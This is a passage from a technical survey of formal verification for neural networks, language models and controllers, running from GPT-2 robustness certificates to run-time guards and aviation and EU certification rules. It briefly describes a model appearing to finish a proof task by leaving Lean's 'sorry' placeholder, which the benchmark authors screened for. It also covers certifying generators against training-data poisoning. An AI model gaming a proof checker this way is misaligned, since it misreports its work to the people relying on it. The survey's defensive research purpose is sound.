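where s₁ to sₙ are the scores. Suppose there are two tokens, and their scores differ by at most 1 in either direction. Each share is then between 0.27 and 0.73. If both tokens have the value 10, the average is exactly 10, but interval arithmetic places it between 5.4 and 14.6, because it allows both shares to be high or low together. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) avoids this by calculating the shares from differences between scores and describing them all with the same symbols, so that a rise in one share comes with a fall in the others.

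Case splitting also helps less with exponentials than with ReLUs. One split removes a ReLU's relaxation error, but an exponential is curved everywhere, so every piece still needs a relaxation.

Longer inputs make these problems worse. GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token in each layer, so a 20-token prompt has 15,360 per layer. Linear bounds that relate every number in one layer to every number in another need a table of 236 million coefficients, or about 1 GB in single precision. For 1,000 tokens, the table would take about 2,400 GB. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* identifies the memory of a single graphics processor as the practical limit on standard bound propagation, and adapts two techniques for training large models to spread these tables over several processors.

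Text can also change in length. A box around the token vectors can represent word replacements, but inserting a word moves every later token to a new position, so the old and new inputs no longer match position by position. A verifier can check some insertions one by one. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about a million ways to insert one token, but more than 10¹² ways to insert two.

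### How large the verified models are

The two vision transformers in the 2026 competition cut a small photograph into square patches and treat each patch as a token:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads (sets of queries, keys and values that work in parallel) | 3 | 3 |
| Patches per photograph | 4 | 16 |
| Accuracy on unmodified images | 59.78% | 62.21% |

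The benchmark's networks have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, according to Ladner and colleagues. The 235-billion-parameter model that answered questions about Feynman is about three million times as large. The benchmark's designers deliberately made the networks shallow and narrow. They also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by the spread of the current values, with batch normalisation, which after training only multiplies by and adds fixed numbers. Although each colour value could change by at most 1/255, α,β-CROWN still left 77 of the 200 queries unresolved.

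*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method that handles the complete GPT-2, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, but its certificates are not proofs. The method checks whether the model's choice of next token survives small changes to the numbers that represent the prompt. Calculating how all 50,257 token scores depend on the prompt is intractable, so the method tracks only some of them. It also uses an error limit estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of prompts for changes of up to 0.002, but testing exposed wrong certificates. A factor of 2 eliminated these and reduced the certified share to 40%.

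The GPT-2 tests used 50 prompts. Passing all 50 rules out only error rates above about 6%, by the 3/n rule. Even that figure is too optimistic if the researchers chose the factor after seeing the same prompts.

Duong, Le and Nguyen, who also develop the verifier NeuralSAT, describe their ZonoGPT (September 2026) as a step "towards" an abstract domain for large GPT models. An abstract domain is a family of simple sets, such as boxes or zonotopes, that a verifier uses for over-approximation.

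### From one token to a whole answer

A next-token certificate covers one step, but every token the model writes becomes part of its next input. If the verifier proves at each step that every prompt in the input set gives the same top token, the whole answer is the same for all of them, assuming the server always picks the top token and its arithmetic doesn't vary. But if proofs succeed for 40% of tokens and the steps are independent, they succeed for ten tokens in a row about once in 10,000 attempts. After a failed step, the verifier has to follow at least two texts.

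If the model draws its tokens at random, the possible answers form a tree, and a probabilistic model checker can add up the probabilities of the bad branches. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies this approach to generated text. The checker has to prune the tree, since GPT-2 could produce about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten tokens. Keeping only five tokens at each step leaves about 10 million texts. If those five tokens have a combined probability of 95% at every step, the remaining texts cover only 60% of the total probability. The other 40% could all be harmful, so the checker can't prove that the risk is below 40%.

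A different guarantee covers tampering with the training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends a defence for classifiers that trains separate models on separate parts of the data and takes a vote among them. Each altered example can affect only one model. Suppose 100 models vote on the first word of a laboratory instruction, and 70 choose "Add", 20 choose "Pipette" and 2 choose a word the developer considers harmful. An attacker must change at least 25 votes to bring "Pipette" level with "Add", and at least 34 to do the same for the harmful word.

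In the paper, "stability" means resistance to any change in the output, and "validity" means resistance to a specified harmful output. Stability can matter as well, since "Add" and "Pipette" begin different procedures. The voting argument doesn't require bounds on the networks' internals, so it works for models of any size, but the developer has to train and run many of them. The argument also doesn't show that the answer was good before the attack.

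Agents add another source of uncertainty because they read text that neither they nor their users wrote, such as web pages and program outputs. If a page may contain any 1,000 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, the agent has about 10⁴⁷⁰¹ possible inputs at that step alone. A useful property would have to hold for all of them, unless the developer defined which pages are allowed. In their overview of policy verification, Marzari and colleagues list only one method specifically for transformers, which covers the robustness of single decisions. They do not consider it ready for trained reinforcement-learning policies.

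### Verifying a classifier of sentences

The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, avoids most of these difficulties by verifying only a small network that reads a language model's output. One of its two datasets contains questions from users who want to know whether they are talking to a machine. European law requires chatbots to disclose this when asked. The other contains medical queries, to which a chatbot might give harmful advice. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, describe the general method behind the benchmark, which works as follows:

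1. Take a sentence and generate variants with the same meaning, by changing characters or words or by asking a language model to rephrase it.
2. Use the language model Sentence-BERT to turn each variant into a vector, here of 30 numbers.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains all these vectors.
4. Prove that a classifier with 128 hidden ReLU neurons gives every point in the box the correct label.

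The proof covers only the final classification step, not Sentence-BERT or the chatbot. Even if the classifier correctly recognises the question "Are you human?", the chatbot may still give a false answer.

The box also fits the sentences poorly. There are about 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and most are not sentences. Dividing each of the 30 dimensions into 1,000 intervals gives 10⁹⁰ small boxes, so at most one in ten billion would contain any text. A box built around real variants contains them, but almost all its other points correspond to no sentence. A counterexample at such a point shows that the classifier is wrong about a vector that no user can produce.

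The opposite error is more dangerous, because a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. Suppose the 30 numbers vary independently from one paraphrase to another. If the box comes from m paraphrases, a new one stays within the range in a single dimension with probability (m − 1)/(m + 1), and within the whole box with probability

$$\left(\frac{m-1}{m+1}\right)^{30}.$$

The chance that a new paraphrase falls inside the box is 0.2% if the box is built from ten paraphrases and 55% if it is built from a hundred. These figures assume that the coordinates of the vectors vary independently. In real vectors they don't, so the true figures will differ, but a proof about a box built from a few examples may miss most of the ways to ask the same question. Enlarging the box covers more paraphrases but may also take in sentences with a different meaning, which the classifier should not give the same label.

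### Proving the program instead of its author

Another approach is to verify the language model's output instead of the model itself. This works best for computer programs, which have an exact meaning. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for both a program and a proof that the program meets its specification. A proof checker accepted or rejected the result. If it was rejected, the model received the error messages and could try again, usually up to five attempts in total.

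| Language | Specifications in the benchmark | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers to fill in many proof steps, whereas a Lean proof must guide the checker more explicitly. The tasks also differ, since more than half of the Lean specifications come from a collection with no counterpart in the other two languages. Some tasks in that collection require several functions that work together.

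These were general-purpose models from 2025 without special training, so the figures soon go out of date. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Research has since moved towards larger software, as in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026).

We don't need to trust the model that wrote the program if a simple checker can confirm its proof, just as we don't need to trust a verifier if a simple checker can confirm its certificates. The check must still catch tricks. In Lean, the word *sorry* stands for a missing proof, so a model could appear to finish its task by leaving it in. Bursuc and colleagues therefore searched every answer for such shortcuts before accepting it.

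They also inspected a sample of the specifications and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. Even a sound specification can be incomplete. One benchmark task is to add two binary numbers, given as lists of zeros and ones. The specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and to have the right value. A program that put a million leading zeros on every result would pass, because they don't change the value.

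Proving that a program is correct doesn't show that the language model that wrote it is safe. The proof is about the program's text, not the model's weights, and would be equally valid if a person or a random generator had written the program. An agent could write a correct sorting function and then email the user's passwords to a stranger. Ruling that out would require a specification for sending email and for every other action the agent can take.

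### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed to do roughly this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their group included Seshia, whose doubts about modelling rush-hour traffic came up earlier, and Max Tegmark, who also worked on the vericoding benchmark. The proposal has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world
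- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The simulated car in a cross-wind has all three: a model of the car's motion, the wind and the sensor; the requirement that the car stay on the road; and the solver's proof, extended by induction. The guarantee may also be a limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to extend this pattern to far more capable systems, for which testing alone would not be enough.

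Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the pattern fails outside simple settings. A proof applies to the physical world only as far as the world model is accurate. Engineers have good models of bridges and aircraft, but nobody has a model that predicts what a new molecule will do in every human body, or how millions of people will react to an AI system's advice. These are the kinds of effects that worry people most about advanced AI.

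Even a perfect model needs accurate measurements of the starting state. If small errors double every second, an error of one millimetre grows to about a kilometre in 20 seconds. Dickson also points out that a proof about a physical system is harder for others to check than a proof in mathematics. Anyone can check the steps of a certificate on a laptop, but someone has to inspect the machine, and keep inspecting it, to know that the certificate applies to it.

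Supporters of the approach accept that every guarantee depends on its world model, but reply that the model can include its own uncertainty by using ranges and sets of possible laws instead of a single prediction. Engineers can also choose designs that are easy to model. For example, the feedback system x′ = 0.9x reduces errors at every step, so it doesn't need a precise starting measurement. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that AI itself would soon make such proofs practical. They also hoped that researchers could extract the algorithms inside neural networks and turn them into code that is easier to verify.

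Wider ranges make a model more credible but leave the agent less freedom. In the car example, the network had a margin of 1.25 when wind shifts were at most 1. If the model allowed for shifts of 2.25, the margin would be zero and no network could pass. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a world model that allowed for such a wide range of human reactions that no answer could pass. The proposal therefore depends on finding models with ranges wide enough to cover what actually happens but narrow enough to permit useful actions.

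Progress since 2024 has been faster on proofs than on world models. The Dafny results support Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that AI would make proofs easier to produce, at least for short programs. Their other hope, extracting algorithms from networks, has led to strong proofs only for very small transformers. As for world models, the controllers in the 2026 ARCH competition still operated in environments with known equations and at most 12 state variables. Neither side has yet tested its position on an agent that talks to people, because no one has written a credible world model for such an agent.

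## Run-time guards and the evidence certifiers accept

A developer who can't verify a policy can put a run-time guard between the policy and the machine it controls. The guard is a simpler component that checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that could lead to harm. Only the guard then needs a safety proof, and that proof has to hold whatever action the policy proposes. The policy can therefore be far too large for any verifier, and its outputs can even vary with the order in which numbers are added.

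### A guard for a braking car

Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. Its policy chooses an acceleration every 0.1 seconds and now requests 2 metres per second squared. The guard calculates whether the car could still stop if it accelerated for 0.1 seconds and then braked fully. In that time the car would travel 2.0 metres and reach 20.2 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes

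$$\frac{20.2^2}{2 \times 5} = 40.8 \text{ metres},$$

so the guard allows the request only if the gap is at least 42.8 metres. Otherwise the car brakes fully. (Before rounding, the sum is 42.814 metres, so the program should use a slightly larger threshold, such as 42.82.)

The safety proof is a short induction that assumes the car can stop in time when the guard is switched on. If the guard allows a request, the car can still stop afterwards, because the guard has just checked this. If the guard refuses a request, the car brakes fully, which continues a stop that was already possible. The proof doesn't depend on the policy, so it holds even if the policy makes requests at random.

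Lui Sha described this arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the system until a monitor finds that its next action could leave the trusted backup controller unable to recover. The backup then takes over. It can perform the task poorly because it only has to keep the system safe. F-16 fighters have carried a guard of this kind since 2014, with the pilot in place of the policy. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the guard rolls it upright and pulls up. The US Air Force credits the guard with saving more than ten pilots.

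### Changing the action as little as possible

Full braking is an abrupt response to a request that is only slightly too high. With a gap of 42.4 metres, the car can't safely accelerate at 2, but it could accelerate at 0.98. A control-barrier filter looks for the permitted action closest to the request. It uses a barrier function like the one in the earlier lorry example, here the stopping distance minus the gap, B = v²/10 − d, which must not become positive. If the car accelerates at u, B changes at the rate v(1 + u/5). At each decision the filter solves

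$$\text{minimise } (u - u_{\text{requested}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v\left(1 + \frac{u}{5}\right) \le -\gamma B, \quad u \ge -5.$$

The designer chooses the positive number γ, which limits how quickly B may approach zero. Because the constraints are linear in u, this is a quadratic program, which small computers can solve quickly. It always has a solution while B is at most zero, since full braking (u = −5) makes the left-hand side zero.

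At 20 metres per second and a gap of 42.4 metres, B is −2.4, and the constraint becomes u ≤ 0.6γ − 5. With γ = 10, the car may accelerate at up to 1 m/s². With γ = 1, it has to brake at 4.4 m/s², and the filter allows the full requested acceleration of 2 m/s² only once the gap reaches 68 metres. The lower γ gives a smoother ride near the obstacle, but the filter intervenes much earlier.

The constraint assumes that the filter updates continuously. If the car holds an acceleration of 1 for 0.1 seconds, it needs a gap of 42.406 metres, six millimetres more than it has. A designer therefore has to add a margin or directly check the state at the next decision, as the switching guard does.

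Singletary, Swann and colleagues combined barrier functions with backup controllers in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022). They kept a remotely piloted drone inside a permitted area at more than 100 kilometres per hour, doing all the computation on a ten-gram microcontroller. The pilot's commands passed through unchanged when the drone was away from the boundary.

### Computing a shield from a finite model

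A program can compute the guard if every state and action can be listed. Manganaris and colleagues trace this idea to reactive synthesis, which generates programs that keep receiving inputs from their environment and satisfy a formal specification by construction. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied it to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018) and called the guard a shield.

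A toy car shows the method. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. In each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves forward at the new speed. It crashes if it moves further than the gap in front of it. The program proceeds as follows:

1. Start with all states in which the car has not crashed.
2. Remove every state from which each action leads to a crash or to a removed state.
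3. Repeat until a round removes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, allow only actions that lead to remaining states.

The first round removes the states with speed 3 and a gap of 0 or 1, and the state with speed 2 and a gap of 0, because even braking causes a crash there. The second round removes speed 3 with a gap of 2, because braking leads to speed 2 with a gap of 0. Later rounds remove nothing. At speed 2 with a gap of 4, the shield lets the car keep its speed but not accelerate, because accelerating would lead to speed 3 with a gap of 1, which the first round removed.

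In a model with unresolved choices, an action is allowed only if every possible outcome is a state the program has not removed. This can make a shield useless. For example, if the road may be icy and any attempt to brake may fail, the model allows a car to slide forever, so the program removes moving states until only those with the car parked remain. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues avoid this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020) by giving the outcomes probabilities. Their shield blocks an action if its risk is too high compared with that of the safest action available.

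Shields of this kind enforce only requirements that can be broken at a specific moment. For example, a shield can keep the office robot of Manganaris and colleagues out of an occupied conference room by blocking the move through the door. But it cannot enforce the requirement to keep visiting both offices. A robot that stands still all day has not yet broken that requirement, because it could still start visiting them the next day, so there is no particular action to block.

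The other limit is the number of states. With twelve state variables at 100 levels each, the program would have to consider 10²⁴ of them. According to Marzari and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated shields mainly in small, discrete tasks. The guards on the F-16 and the racing drone work at full scale because they evaluate only the current state and a short prediction from it. But someone must first design a backup manoeuvre or barrier function, or train and verify one.

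### When the guarantee fails

The braking guard's guarantee holds only if the car can brake at least as hard as the guard assumes. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 metres per second squared, stopping from 20.2 metres per second takes 51.0 metres. A car that accelerated with a gap of 42.8 metres would have 40.8 metres left in which to brake and would hit the obstacle at about 9 metres per second. The guard could detect the error by comparing the actual braking with the assumed value, but only once the car had begun to brake, which would be too late to prevent the collision.

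The sensors matter just as much. If the speed reading can be 0.5 metres per second too low and the gap reading one metre too high, the guard must require a measured gap of 45.9 metres. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, it needs about six metres more. Engineers can measure the limits of these errors. An obstacle that the sensors miss altogether is worse, because the guard has no gap to check. A guard on a self-driving car therefore still depends on perception networks, and nobody can write the property "no pedestrian is missed" for them.

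A guard also needs a safe action to fall back on. A car can stop, but an aircraft in flight can't, so its backup might be to climb or circle in clear air. Sometimes no action is safe. If another vehicle is following the car too closely, the filter may have one constraint that requires hard braking and another that forbids it, so the quadratic program has no solution. Designers can relax one of the constraints, but they lose the guarantee it provided.

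### The cost in performance

A guard that always assumes bad conditions is often more cautious than necessary. If the braking guard always assumes a wet road, it requires 53.0 metres before it allows the acceleration, and on a dry road it intervenes ten metres earlier than it needs to. In traffic, other cars might keep moving into the larger gap. If the guard measured the road's grip, it could allow a smaller gap on a dry road, but the guarantee would then depend on that measurement.

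The policy and the guard can also conflict. If the policy keeps requesting the same forbidden action, the car may stop in front of an obstacle that it could have driven around. One remedy is to train the policy with the guard in place, so that it learns which actions have an effect. This can also speed up learning, because the agent spends less time failing. In the Pac-Man and service-robot experiments of Jansen and colleagues, learning with a shield took orders of magnitude fewer episodes. However, a policy trained this way may rely on the guard, so if the guard is later removed, the policy could be more dangerous than one trained without a guard.

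No single figure captures the cost of a guard, because the cost depends on how often the policy approaches the limit.

### Three properties of a remaining-life estimator

To get approval, a developer has to satisfy a certification authority as well as produce a valid proof. Aviation authorities already accept proofs about ordinary software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for airborne software, describes how an applicant can use formal methods in place of some tests. But the main standard relies on engineers being able to trace code back to written requirements, which they can't do with a network's weights.

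Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, looked for useful properties that an authority might accept for a network. Its example estimates how long a mechanical part such as a bearing will last, from a series of sensor measurements and information about the flight. Müller, Brix and colleagues describe three such networks in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (2022), with three kinds of property:

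| Property | What it requires | Input set |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The estimate changes little when some measurements change | 2 to 16 inputs, each changed by 5% to 40% |
| Monotonicity | The estimate does not rise when signs of wear increase | Shifts of 5% to 20% from a given reading |
| If-then | The estimate lies in an expected range | Stated ranges of the inputs |

These properties cover some of what a maintenance engineer would expect, but each has gaps. The networks have several hundred inputs, so a proof of robustness to noise in 16 of them doesn't cover noise in all the measurements at once. The monotonicity property compares every worn state with one fixed reading. Checking this needs only one copy of the network, because the estimate at the fixed reading is a known number. But the property can hold even when the estimate rises as the part wears out. For example, it holds if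 the estimate is 100 hours at the fixed reading, 80 hours with 5% more wear and 95 hours with 15% more, because both later estimates are below 100.

In 2023, Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, with the remaining-life estimator as its example. It examined which of EASA's objectives for machine learning could be met with the help of formal methods. The report was research and created no obligations.

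### Aviation rules in 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that they set general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal is meant to apply these standards to individual areas of aviation.

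EASA (2026) describes several kinds of evidence, including verification and validation, robustness testing, performance monitoring and change control, within a declared operational domain. The amount of evidence should grow with the safety risk and with how far people rely on the system. A proof of local robustness could supply part of this evidence, but EASA does not list formal proof as a condition for approval. A proof over small boxes of inputs would also leave most of the operational domain unverified, so the applicant would still need tests and representative data.

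Other parts of EASA's approach suit verification well. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as ruling out learning during operation for certified systems. Developers have to train offline and introduce each update through a documented process, so the weights stay fixed between updates and a proof about them stays valid until the next one. EASA also plans to limit how critical the early systems can be, which keeps them out of the roles where a proof would matter most.

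The development process that EASA worked out with the company Daedalean checks a network after training and again after engineers convert it into the version that will run on the aircraft. The second check should reveal differences in rounding.

EASA argues that an AI-based tool may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but does need it if people rely on the output without that check. If authorities applied the same reasoning to network verifiers, they might not have to examine a verifier's code when a small proof checker had confirmed its proof certificates.

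Reinforcement learning entered EASA's guidance only in June 2026, in a draft concept paper (EASA, 2026) that also covers advanced automation, where a human may be remote or absent. In such a system no pilot can act as the backup controller, so any backup has to be automatic. Even with a pilot present, EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

The aviation industry's own standard, to be numbered ED-324 and ARP6983, is also unfinished. EUROCAE, a European standards body, is writing it with SAE International. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard to establish best practice for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. EUROCAE released a draft for comment in August 2025. The responsible working group's page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, so no applicant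 can yet be held to it. A companion document on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

ASTM F3269, an industry standard for run-time guards, describes how to bound the behaviour of an aircraft system that contains a complex function by adding a monitor and a recovery function. Developers can use it to argue for using a component they can't fully verify, but they still have to justify the monitor, the recovery function and the assumptions behind both.

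### ISO/IEC 24029-2 and the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the standard most directly concerned with proof. It explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, and covers how much outputs can vary over an input set, which inputs a decision depends on and which states a system can reach. The standard is voluntary. A company that claims to follow it has to use formal methods but chooses the property and input set itself, so a buyer learns little from a claim of conformity without those details.

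Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and where appropriate their developers must take measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article sets no distance ε, certified accuracy or maximum failure rate. It does not require formal proof, so a developer could offer a proof as evidence or rely on tests.

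The duty applies to aircraft indirectly. The Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules take the Act's requirements into account, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to those requirements.

Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, developers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Switching to a trusted backup controller fits that description, but the Act does not require anyone to prove that the switch happens in time.
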